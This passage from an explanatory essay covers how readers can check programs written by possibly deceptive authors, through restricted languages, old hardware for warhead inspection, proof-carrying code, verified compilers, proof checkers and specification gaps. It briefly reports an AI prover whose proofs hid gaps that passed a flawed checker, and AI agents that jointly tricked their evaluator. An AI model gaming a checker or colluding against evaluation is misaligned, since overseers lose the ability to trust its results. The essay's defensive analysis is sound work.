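This is correct, but the reader has to work out the order of the tests from a row of `if`s and `else`s. A strict limit on lines rewards authors for writing like this. A better rule would limit what the reader has to check, such as the number of ways the program can move money and the number of conditions on each.

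### A short program that nobody can predict

Some programs are short and easy to read, but nobody knows what they will do. Here is a version of the deposit with an extra loop:

```
when MONITOR reports a breach:
    n = the positive whole number in AUTHOR's latest message
    while n is not 1:
        if n is even: n = n / 2
        else: n = 3 * n + 1
    send 100 units to READER
```

If the author sends 6, n becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, and the program pays the reader. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. If it is true, and the computer has unlimited time and memory, the reader always gets paid. If it is false, an author who knows an exception can send that number, and the loop will run forever.

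ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open. It also presents a September 2026 result by Lech Mazur, which proves that at least a fixed share of the numbers below any large limit reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, or about 145 steps for a number n near a million. This doesn't help the reader, because the program's author chooses the number and needs only one exception.

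An unsolved question is also a poor basis for a promise because the author may learn the answer first. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 when AI produced a proof in November 2026, as covered in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anyone with early access to such a proof could have known what a program that depended on the hypothesis would do, while everyone else thought the question was still open.

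The reader can remove the problem by asking for a limit on the loop. If the loop stops after 1,000 steps and the program then pays the reader anyway, the payment no longer depends on the conjecture. Some programming languages require every loop to have such a limit.

### Languages that leave things out

Vyper, the Ethereum language whose compiler once produced faulty locks, has this requirement. Its designers also went further than most in trying to prevent deception. An earlier version of the documentation for Vyper set the goal that it should be "maximally difficult to write misleading code", and that simplicity for the reader should come before simplicity for the writer. It explained what was wrong with each feature that the designers had left out:

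- In many languages, two functions can share a name if they take different inputs. A call to `foo("hello")` might then record a greeting, while `foo("hello", "world")` steals the user's money.
- Some languages let programmers redefine symbols such as `+`, so that an innocent-looking sum could send money.
- Solidity has modifiers, which are named pieces of code that run before or after a function. A short word beside the function's name can add conditions or changes that the reader has to look up elsewhere.
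- With inheritance, a program takes functions from other files, and the reader needs to know which version wins if two have the same name.
- Inline assembly lets a program use low-level instructions. A reader can then no longer find every use of a variable by searching for its name.

These rules would hinder some of the contest entries. Iglesias's consent trick, for instance, used a storage slot identified by a 64-digit number. Solidity programmers normally need inline assembly to use such a slot, so the trick would at least have to be written differently in Vyper.

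The newer Vyper's *Overview* keeps nearly all of these exclusions but drops the sentence about misleading code. It now justifies them mainly as a way to stop developers from introducing dangerous patterns by accident. Preventing accidents and preventing deception overlap, but a deceptive author can look for whatever the rules still allow. Vyper still allows decoys that need no misleading constructs, such as a refund guarded by a secret phrase, an administrator's key kept by the author or a price read from a small trading pool.

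### Programs that always halt

Bitcoin has a more limited language, Script, for stating who may spend a sum of money and when. O'Connor (2017) explains in *Simplicity* that Script has branches but no loops, so every program halts and the Collatz trick is impossible.

But a program that always halts may still be hard to understand. In *Miniscript*, Wuille, Poelstra and colleagues (2023) write that it remains "highly nontrivial" to work out from a script which conditions allow someone to spend the money. They therefore defined a stricter subset, Miniscript, which covers signatures, time locks (conditions that hold only after a certain time), hashes whose secret input must be revealed, and combinations of these. Software can read a Miniscript program and list every way to spend the money.

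Here is a version of the deposit, with T standing for the start of day 37:

```
in words:        READER and MONITOR both sign,
                 or AUTHOR signs at time T or later

in Miniscript:   or_i(and_v(v:pk(READER), pk(MONITOR)),
                      and_v(v:pk(AUTHOR), after(T)))
```

Here `pk` requires a signature from the named party, while `v:` and the endings of `or_i` and `and_v` only select the low-level instructions. If the firm breaks its promise, the monitor signs a payment to the neighbour. Otherwise, the firm can collect its money from day 37 onward.

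This version differs slightly from the table because Miniscript's time locks can set when a way to spend the deposit becomes available, but not when it ends. So after day 37, the neighbour and the monitor can still claim the deposit if the firm hasn't collected it. The firm can prevent this by collecting promptly, but the two parties should know about it before they sign.

An author could also add a third option to the program, such as "or AUTHOR signs and reveals the secret phrase". Miniscript permits this, but the software would list it with the others, and the neighbour could refuse.

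Simplicity, the language O'Connor proposed, can express much more. It has no loops, and no function can call itself. Every input comes from a finite set, so in principle a reader can settle any question about a program by trying every input, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Software can also calculate an upper limit on the computing resources a program will use before it runs.

A finite set of inputs can be far too large to search. The core of the SHA-256 hash function turns 768 bits into 256. O'Connor points out that a table of all its results would take 2⁷⁷⁶ bits. Written in Simplicity, the same function consists of 3,274,442 basic operations, or 1,130 after merging the repeated parts. The function always halts, but knowing that doesn't help anyone find an input that produces a particular hash.

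Blockstream's *Simplicity Launches on Liquid Mainnet* announced the language's first live use, on a network linked to Bitcoin, eight years after O'Connor's paper. The company, which developed Simplicity, promises that people can know "every possible outcome" of a contract before it runs. For a refund guarded by a hash, the reader can know there are two outcomes, but not whether the author can bring about the bad one.

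Simplicity's rules are simple for a machine, but its programs are hard for people to read. This is O'Connor's program for changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0:

```
not := comp (pair iden unit) (case (injr unit) (injl unit))
```

*Bithoven* (2026), a proposal for another Bitcoin language, also criticizes Simplicity's design as unsuited to writing contracts that people can read intuitively. Blockstream offers a more readable language that a compiler translates into Simplicity, but the reader then has to check or trust that compiler.

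### Texts the reader already knows

A reader can avoid most of the work of checking a program by accepting only a standard template. O'Connor notes that almost all Bitcoin programs follow a few simple templates for checking signatures. Poelstra remarked during Miniscript's development that with structured templates, "you can get away with not really understanding script".

The copy-matching program in the Prisoner's Dilemma relied on the same idea, but it rejected any text that differed from its own. A template is more flexible because it has blanks for details such as the monitor's account, the deadline and the amount. The reader compares the fixed part with a trusted copy, which a computer can do perfectly, and then checks what the author filled in. The template helps only if the reader makes this comparison. In the Tornado Cash case, voters had only the attacker's claim that the new proposal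 used the same logic as an old one.

Software can also check some of the blanks. A blog post by Wuille and Poelstra, also titled *Miniscript*, describes companies that jointly hold bitcoins and sometimes need to change the script that controls them. With Miniscript, each company can automatically confirm that a proposed script includes its own key and that the script's emergency exit opens late enough. In the deposit, the neighbour's software could check the neighbour's key and the date in the same way, but it could not check whether the account in the monitor's blank belongs to an independent monitor.

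Honest reviewers and thieves both examine a widely used template more closely than a program written for one deal. A flaw in the template affects everyone who uses it, but a single author has less chance of planting a flaw for a particular promise if the template is older than the deal.

### Forty-year-old chips for inspecting warheads

Researchers at Princeton University applied this reasoning about age to hardware. The warhead check in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest needs a computer that both countries trust. In the early 2000s, American officials showed Russian inspectors a green light to confirm that weapon components were real. Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) reports that one inspector was unimpressed because the light proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

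The Princeton group first tried open software on a modern computer. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, describes the prototype, which the group built in 2015 for about $700. The test that compared two radiation spectra took only five lines of code, but it ran on a Linux system and a modern processor, and the manufacturer had not published the full design of the circuit board.

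For the next version, the group used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, fitted all of the software into about 4,000 bytes. The device works as follows:

1. It records 262,144 gamma rays from the object, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 256 channels.
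2. It uses a known source of radiation to correct the energy scale.
3. It merges the channels into 12 broad groups and compares them with the groups from a trusted reference.
4. It accepts the object if the difference is below a limit that the two countries have agreed on.

The measure of difference is

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in group i for the inspected object and Tᵢ is the count for the reference. If a group should have 400 counts and has 440, it adds 40²/400 = 4 to the total. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a radioactive cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The two sets of results were clearly distinct.

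They give two main reasons to trust an old chip. First, it has so little computing power that hidden software would be hard to fit. Second, a flaw planted in the 1970s would have had to defeat an inspection device whose hardware and software nobody had designed yet, and to go unnoticed ever since. Enthusiasts have also photographed the 6502 in detail and built working copies transistor by transistor, so inspectors know what a genuine one should look like.

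The argument depends on the chip being old, or at least matching the old design. Factories still make 6502s, and a country that wanted to cheat could put a different chip in the same casing. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known design using X-ray microscopy, or to establish a chip's age, but had not done either. The processor also receives its measurements from an add-on card with newer components, and a corrupted card could feed false measurements to a genuine 6502.

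Simpler software is also less sensitive to small differences between spectra, a trade-off Kütt and colleagues had already noted. The caesium test shows that 12 groups can reveal an accidental difference, but the experiment did not include a fake designed to match all 12 totals, which is what a dishonest country would make.

Most earlier teams also wanted a simple device, but Kütt and Glaser found that few had built one. One American system used five computers, and another ran Windows XP. Glaser blames the habit of adding one feature after another until nobody fully understands the result. Agreeing on a fixed limit on complexity before the design begins gives the inspectors a reason to refuse more features.

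### What a simple program cannot promise

Simple programs can express only simple promises. A Miniscript program can release a deposit when the right people sign, but it can't run a lending service. In O'Connor's design, a Simplicity program can read only the transaction it is checking. That protects it from an attacker who distorts the price in a trading pool, but the program also can't look up a price, so someone has to supply it. The bank's loan model, with its millions of numbers, would fail all four requirements.

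A simple program can sometimes limit what a complicated one can do. Suppose a fund trades clients' money using software that no client can check. A short program could hold the money and release at most 10 units a month to the trading software. A client who has read only the short program knows that the fund can't lose more than 60 units of the clients' money in the first six months. The client doesn't know whether the fund will follow its advertised strategy, but may be willing to risk a loss of that size.

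Even for a promise to keep a plant shut, the firm may want exceptions for an emergency, a safety inspection and a partial reopening that the neighbour has approved. Adding these as three yes-or-no conditions would expand the deposit table from 12 cells to 96. The neighbour could still check them all in an afternoon, but would be more likely to make a mistake. Alternatively, the parties could keep the 12 cells and let the monitor decide what counts as a breach. The code would stay simple, but the firm would gain more by bribing the monitor, who could now excuse a reopening as an emergency instead of having to deny that it happened.

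## What does a formal proof about the code establish?

A patient reader can check a table of 12 cells by hand, and perhaps one of 96, but not the many thousands of cases in a larger program. A proof can cover them all, and if the author writes it in a formal language, a computer can check every step. DupocBot also relied on proofs, but had to find them itself. The reader's job is much easier if the author, who should know why the program works, supplies the proof.

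### The author proves, the reader checks

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, turned this idea into a protocol called proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system to run a stranger's program inside its own kernel, where a single bad instruction can corrupt the whole machine. The protocol has four steps:

1. The reader publishes a policy. It defines what the program may do, what the program can assume when it starts, and which rules and axioms a proof may use.
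2. The author writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The reader's own tool goes through the program and derives a statement called the verification condition. If this statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker tests whether the author's proof is a valid proof of exactly that statement, and the reader rejects the program if it isn't.

The reader has to derive the statement independently in step 3, because otherwise a dishonest author could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

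The program's author does nearly all the work. The first programs to go through the protocol were packet filters, which select the network messages that an application receives. Necula and Lee needed 5 to 10 seconds to generate each proof, and sometimes a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further safety checks, which made them faster than filters protected by other methods.

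The reader doesn't need to trust the author or know how the author found the proof. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy and is safe to run. But the reader must supply the axioms, because one false axiom from a dishonest author could be enough to prove anything.

An honest author may fail to find a proof for a safe program. Necula and Lee point out that the author can then add a test to the program to make the proof easier. In the deposit program, for example, the author could put "only if day >= 30" before any payment to the firm.

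### A proof about the deposit

The neighbour cares most that the firm never gets the money once the monitor has reported a breach before day 30. Let `a` be the number of units the program has sent to the author so far, and let `b` be true once the monitor has reported such a breach. This requirement is then "if `b`, then `a` = 0".

The number of possible message histories has no limit, so the proof uses an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every message. The property alone isn't strong enough to be one. If `b` were true, `a` were 0 and `settled` were false, the property would hold, but a message on day 30 would refund the author and break it. The program can never reach that state, and the invariant has to rule it out. This one does, with `day` standing for the day of the latest message:

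1. If `day` < 30, then `a` = 0.
2. If `b`, then `settled` is true and `a` = 0.

The reader's tool can work out what needs proving by starting at the end of each branch and going backwards, as Necula and Lee's tool does. For the branch that refunds the author, it gets:

```
after the branch:
    (if day < 30 then a = 0)        and  (if b then settled and a = 0)
before "settled = true":
    (if day < 30 then a = 0)        and  (if b then a = 0)
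before "send 100 units to AUTHOR":
    (if day < 30 then a + 100 = 0)  and  (if b then a + 100 = 0)
simplified:
    day >= 30                       and  b is false
```

The payment adds 100 to `a`, so the tool replaces `a` with `a + 100`. That sum can't be 0, so neither "if" condition may hold. The author therefore has to prove that the day is 30 or later, which the branch tests, and that `b` is false. If `b` were true, `settled` would also be true by part 2 of the invariant, and the program would have ignored the message.

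The other cases are easier:

| Case | What the author must prove | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `a` is 0 and `b` is false | nothing has happened yet |
| Already settled | `a` is 0 if the day is before 30 | the previous message came no later, so part 1 applied then too |
| Breach report before day 30 | `a` is still 0 | part 1 applied, and this payment goes to the reader |
| Any other message before day 30 | `a` is still 0 | part 1 applied, and no money moves |

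The proof depends on two assumptions that are easy to overlook. Dates must never go backwards, and `READER` and `AUTHOR` must be different accounts, because if they were the same, the payment to the reader would also increase `a`. The neighbour's policy has to state both assumptions. The firm could satisfy the second by using another of its own accounts as `READER`, so the neighbour must also check that `READER` is their own account.

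The decoys from earlier sections fail this check even if nobody notices anything odd. The branch unlocked by a secret phrase also pays the author, so the author would have to prove that it runs only from day 30 onward. That claim is false if the author knows the phrase, so a sound proof system can't prove it. The clause that discards messages on day 17 fails too, because a breach report on that day makes `b` true and leaves `settled` false.

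The author can also supply the invariants. Necula showed this in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) with a routine that sums the numbers in a list. The programmer marks the start of the loop with the invariant that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The reader need not trust such invariants, because a false one makes the proof fail.

### What a verified compiler preserves

The deposit proof covers ten lines of source code, but a faulty or corrupted compiler could still turn them into a program that does something else. Necula and Lee avoided this problem by proving properties of the machine instructions directly. Another solution is to prove that the compiler translates correctly.

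The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed for the language C. Its main theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs and whether it stops or runs forever. In simplified form:

```
if    CompCert translates source S into machine code C,
and   S never does anything that the C language leaves undefined,
then  every behaviour of C is a behaviour that S allows
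```

The word "allows" is in the theorem because a C compiler can sometimes choose, for example, which of two function calls to run first. CompCert may also reject a program without violating the theorem.

CompCert translates in many small passes, and most have a proof that compares the program before and after. The proof defines when a state of the new version corresponds to a state of the old one, then shows that their starting states correspond and that whenever the old version takes a step, the new one can produce the same output and reach a corresponding state. The final code is deterministic, so it can't do anything else. For a few difficult jobs, such as choosing which values to keep in the processor's registers, an unproved program produces a candidate answer and a proved checker accepts or rejects it. Proof-carrying code divides the work the same way.

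The theorem's second condition matters a great deal to a reader who suspects the author. Ghislain Lemaur's contest entry wrote two bytes past the end of a variable, which C leaves undefined, so CompCert's theorem does not cover that program. Other tricks survive because the compiler faithfully preserves what the source code does, so Scott Craver's vote counter would still multiply Bush's votes by the variable `l`.

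### A test with random programs

In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study that tested CompCert against ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and print a checksum of their variables at the end. A program should print the same checksum whichever correct compiler is used, so if one compiler's result differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

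Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert also had faults at first, but they were outside the parts the proof covered. Some were in the unverified front end, which prepared the C source for the verified passes. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which does not fit in 16 bits.

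The Utah researchers found bugs in the optimising passes of every other compiler they tested, but found no such bugs in CompCert. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing its development version without finding another wrong translation. The random test programs contained no floating-point numbers, so the study provides no evidence about arithmetic like that in the warhead check.

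A proof could also have caught the Vyper compiler's faulty locks. The compiler's developers would have had to state that functions sharing a lock can't interrupt each other, and the proof would have failed at the step that gave each function its own lock.

### Can a proof rule out Thompson's attack?

CompCert's theorem is about the compiler as a mathematical function, but people run an executable file. To produce that file, a tool converts the function into OCaml code, which an ordinary OCaml compiler then translates. If someone had corrupted the OCaml compiler, it could insert Thompson's back door into CompCert without changing the proof. Diverse double-compiling would be one way to check for this.

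CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, closes this gap. Its developers wrote it in its own language and ran it on its own source inside a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. This produced machine code and a theorem that this exact code correctly implements the compiler. No other compiler produces the final file. An attacker would have to corrupt the proof assistant so that it accepted a false theorem, and others could expose this by checking the proof with different software.

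The third approach accepts any compiler and checks its output each time. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose C code has a proof that it does what its specification requires. The original proof took the compiler's correctness for granted. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed that assumption for about 9,500 lines of C compiled with ordinary GCC:

1. They translated the machine instructions back into mathematical functions, with a proof that each function matches its instructions.
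2. They translated the C code into the same form.
3. Automatic solvers then proved, function by function, that the machine code did only what the C code allowed.

If a corrupted GCC had added a back door to one of these functions, the comparison would have failed. The check does not cover seL4's hand-written assembly code, and it relies on the solvers working correctly.

### What remains in the trusted base

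Necula writes that the reader has to trust only a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of the policy. But the policy includes the logic, a model of the machine and the tool that turns code into statements to be proved, and an error in any of these can make a valid proof worthless.

A model always leaves something out. Necula and Lee's model of the Alpha processor omits caches, timing and interrupts, because they thought a complete description would be too complex to trust. The deposit proof treats a payment as a single step, although on Ethereum the recipient's code can interrupt the program at that point, as in the thefts from Curve. To show that such an interruption can't harm the deposit, the proof would also have to track the balance. If a proof made the same simplification for a contract that pools many people's money, it could certify a program that thieves can empty.

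Models and tools also contain ordinary mistakes. A recent project that verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, found 11 bugs in xv6. It also found one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor and another in the software that converts this description for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems. They traced these to false assumptions about parts the proofs relied on but did not cover.

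Designers can shrink the tool that generates the statements by moving the meaning of each machine instruction into the published policy, but this makes the proofs longer. They can also build the tool inside a proof assistant, which then checks each step the tool takes. A presentation by Lean (2026) reports that building it this way has not scaled well so far.

### When the checker is wrong

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it. He describes the checker as a small, verified program and says it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. This is the right design, but few of the checkers in everyday use have themselves been proved correct.

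Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq (then called Coq), the proof assistant behind CompCert. In one case, a component that speeds up calculations mishandled data types with more than 255 alternatives, which allowed users to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including "this deposit is safe", so an author who discovers such a bug and keeps it secret can certify any deceptive program.

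The usual response is to check the proof with several independent programs, which is practical because a checker is far smaller than the software that helps people find proofs. Programmers have written separate checkers for Lean, including one in Rust and one in Lean itself. To get a false proof accepted, an author would need a fault that affects every checker the reader uses. As with AI reviewers, the checkers may miss some of the same errors, because they all implement the same logic and their programmers can misread the same rule. Sozeau's group and the developers of the checker Candle went further and proved their checkers correct. Candle's proof extends to its machine code, thanks to CakeML.

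A dishonest author may find it easier to attack the software around the checker than the checker itself. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and it can define new notation, so the statement shown on the screen may differ from the one Lean proved. The file can also contain gaps in a proof, marked `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning so that people can work on unfinished proofs.

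In 2025, several proofs that the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written for university competition problems turned out to contain such holes. The proofs used a command that searches for a helpful theorem. When the search failed, the version of Lean in the test could leave a gap without the usual warning. The model need not have intended to cheat, since training rewards whatever passes the test. Duclaux and colleagues mention 2026 incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them. Those incidents did not involve formal proofs, but they suggest that agents will look for weaknesses in whatever checks their work.

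The neighbour can guard against most of this by writing the statement to be proved in a separate file instead of taking it from the author. The author's file should run only on an isolated computer, which extracts the bare proof and passes it to two or more checkers. The neighbour should also list every axiom the proof uses. Lean normally records a hole in the proof as an extra axiom, so it would appear in the list.

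### How AI changed the cost

Until recently, a proof took more work than most authors could manage. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on CompCert at about 3 person-years and that on seL4 at about 20. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that develops AI for verification. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test is a small program that passes an input to a library and checks whether the library crashes. Claude had to prove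 that no input could cause a crash.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof for each of 239 test programs. Each proof shows that, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Rocq checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

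Testing could not cover every input under 64 megabytes, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible files of exactly one kilobyte. If a hidden trigger makes one of these programs crash on any input under 64 megabytes, the proof has to fail.

The result also has clear limits:

- It applies to the compiled test programs, so a function that no test calls may still contain bugs.
- Each program runs on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in.
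- For some libraries, Claude first repaired bugs that it had found, so the proof applies to the repaired version.
- A program that gives wrong answers without crashing or failing an assertion still passes.

The last limit matters most for a commitment program, because a deposit that refunds the firm on day 3 would pass if it did so without crashing.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its headline. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

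OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. This is a stronger result because it covers whether the output is right as well as whether the program crashes.

| Project | Proof length | Effort | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 42,000 lines | about 3 person-years | compiled code does only what the source allows |
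| seL4 | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years | the kernel's C code does what its specification requires |
| Claude, 123 libraries | about 180 million lines | a few weeks | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 megabytes |

Claude's proofs are 900 times as long as seL4's, though nobody had tried to make them short. They also establish much less, since ruling out crashes is a far weaker result than proving that an operating system does everything its specification requires. The seL4 team also had to build many of its tools. Even with these differences, the saving in human work is very large. Anthropic's announcement lists 15 authors, and even if each had worked on the project for a full month, the total would be about 1.25 person-years.

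Theorem, a company that sells this kind of work, measured how much human time AI saves on an easier task. Its AI translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved the translation correct. This took about two days of human work, and Theorem estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 years.

Most people run these libraries on Intel, AMD or ARM processors, whose instruction sets are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete program for x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD processors use. Zellic and V12, both security companies, had started in mid-September, using AI models under expert guidance. They worked on the executable so that the proof would not rely on trusting the compiler.

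Their proof also had to cover glibc, the standard Linux library that runs before the program's own code. A glibc routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the processor they chose, while the equivalent in the simpler library that Anthropic used has 14. The proof assumes one specific processor, a Linux system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the running program. It also does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

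Proofs are now easy enough to produce that the neighbour can reasonably demand one from the firm. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove and which model and assumptions to use. They work for a company that sells such services, but Duclaux and colleagues' experience with open-source game theory suggests the same.

That project, which settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, produced about 159,000 lines of Lean in two months. AI agents wrote most of them, but the researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. The work leaves no step unproved and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. It builds on an existing library of mathematical logic and ten definitions of its own. A sceptic has to judge whether the library, the ten definitions and the theorem statements mean what the researchers intended,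 but can leave the rest to Lean's proof checker.

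## What can a verified program do that its specification never mentions?

Suppose the neighbour asks for a proof about the deposit program but lets the firm choose the statement to prove. The firm proposes to prove that whenever the contract is active and the monitor has reported a breach before day 30, the program has paid the reader 100 units. Let `b` again be true once the monitor has reported such a breach, and let `r` be the number of units the program has sent to the reader. The statement is then "if `active` and `b`, then `r` = 100".

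The variable `active` starts as true and nothing in the ten lines changes it, so the proof is easy. Then the firm adds a function:

```
when a message arrives:
    if settled or not active: ignore the message
    else if sender == AUTHOR and text == "deactivate":
        active = false
        send 100 units to AUTHOR
    else if day < 30 and sender == MONITOR and text == "breach":
        ... (the rest as before)
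```

The proof needs one more case, which is trivial because `active` is false after the new branch. The firm can deactivate the contract on day 10, collect its 100 units and reopen the plant. When the monitor reports the breach on day 12, the program ignores the message. Every sound proof checker will accept the proof, because the statement is true of this program, but the program no longer holds the firm to its promise.

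The requirement in the previous section, "if `b`, then `a` = 0", would have exposed the trick, since by day 12 `b` is true and the author already has the money. But a program that ignores every message also satisfies that requirement, and it never pays the neighbour. The neighbour needs a statement with two parts, both true after every message:

```
1. if day < 30:  the program still holds the 100 units, or r = 100
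2. if b:         r = 100
```

Part 1 allows the money to leave before day 30 only if it goes to the reader. Part 2 requires a payment for every reported breach, with no condition that the firm can switch off. The deactivation function violates part 1 on day 10, and the program that ignores every message violates part 2 at the first report. The original ten lines satisfy both parts.

### What specifications leave out

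A specification can fail its reader in at least six ways. In each row below, the program in the right column satisfies the statement in the middle column.

| Omission | Statement | Program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| A condition the author can make false | if `active` and `b`, then `r` = 100 | the author can deactivate the contract |
| A missing "only if" | if day >= 30 and `b` is false, the author can collect the 100 units | the author can also collect them on day 3 |
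| Silence about what must not change | a report before `deadline` sends 100 units to `READER` | the author can change `deadline` or the account stored in `READER` |
| No guarantee that the promised act happens | if `b`, then `a` = 0 | the program ignores every message |
| Behaviour outside the modelled interface | parts 1 and 2 hold after every "breach" or refund message | an "upgrade" message, absent from the model, replaces the code |
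| Assumed facts about inputs | if the monitor reports every breach before day 30, every breach costs the firm 100 units | the monitor's report arrives on day 30, and the firm gets a refund |

Specifications often consist of a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what it then guarantees. An author can weaken a promise by narrowing the precondition or loosening the postcondition. If the precondition is never true or the postcondition is always true, every program passes, and researchers call the specification vacuous. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) warns that even a model checker, a tool that explores a system's possible states, can pass a specification that asserts nothing.

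Some specification languages help with particular omissions. ACSL, a language for specifying C programs, has an `assigns` clause that lists everything a function may change. The equivalent in the deposit would be a line requiring `READER`, `MONITOR` and the deadline to keep their original values.

The program that ignores every message satisfies most safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, because it does nothing. It can still fail liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In *Specula* (2026), AI agents wrote formal models of 48 existing systems, and 99.1% of the invariants they generated were safety properties. The work still uncovered 249 bugs, so safety properties are useful, but a reader who expects a payment also needs assurance that it will happen. The deposit mostly avoids this problem because it pays in the same step in which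 the report arrives, so part 2 can require immediate payment. For a program that pays later, the statement should include a deadline.

Assumptions about inputs can fail even when the author is honest. In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from an escrow contract of the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the contract did what its designers intended. The contract relied on a single outside service to authenticate messages from other blockchains, and the attacker had compromised that service. Runtime Verification sells formal verification, but its account also warns that a proof of the contract alone would have missed this weakness.

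### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), mentioned in the previous section, shows where such gaps occur in practice. The researchers read and tested the code of three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
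|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | a client could smuggle extra commands into a single request |
| Verification tools | 3 | after the prover crashed, a build tool reported every program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | nothing required the server to ignore duplicate requests |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Users of four comparable unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The proofs seem to have worked very well for what they covered. One of the 11 crashes and errors in the first row occurred in code generated from a proved function, but the proof did not cover memory use. The code ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

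The missing rule about duplicates is closest to what a dishonest author would want. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, and the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's server would ignore the second copy, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behaviour by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, so an author could have published that version with a valid proof.

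IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour left duplicates for the application to handle. They added a comment to make this clear. The researchers had not noticed the omission at first, although they were reading the specification carefully.

The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that if a post says a photo has been uploaded, the photo exists. Instead, after testing that the post was "Uploaded", it checked that the post was not empty, which was bound to be true.

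### A handshake that researchers had proved secure

WPA2 is a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. In 2005, researchers published a proof that its core was secure, including the four-message handshake in which a laptop and a router agree on a key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it without guessing the password. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe the attack, which Vanhoef and Piessens named KRACK:

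1. After the third message, the laptop installs the key and sets a counter to 0. It encrypts each piece of data with the key and the current value of the counter, which then goes up. The encryption is secure only if no value occurs twice with the same key.
2. The laptop confirms the installation in the fourth message, and the attacker blocks it.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
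4. The laptop reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to 0. It then encrypts new data with old counter values, which allows the attacker to decrypt messages.

The 2005 proof covered the secrecy of the key, and the attacker doesn't need the key. Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the proof, each of which would have been enough to hide the attack:

- The model did not describe the properties of the encryption, so repeating a counter value had no consequences.
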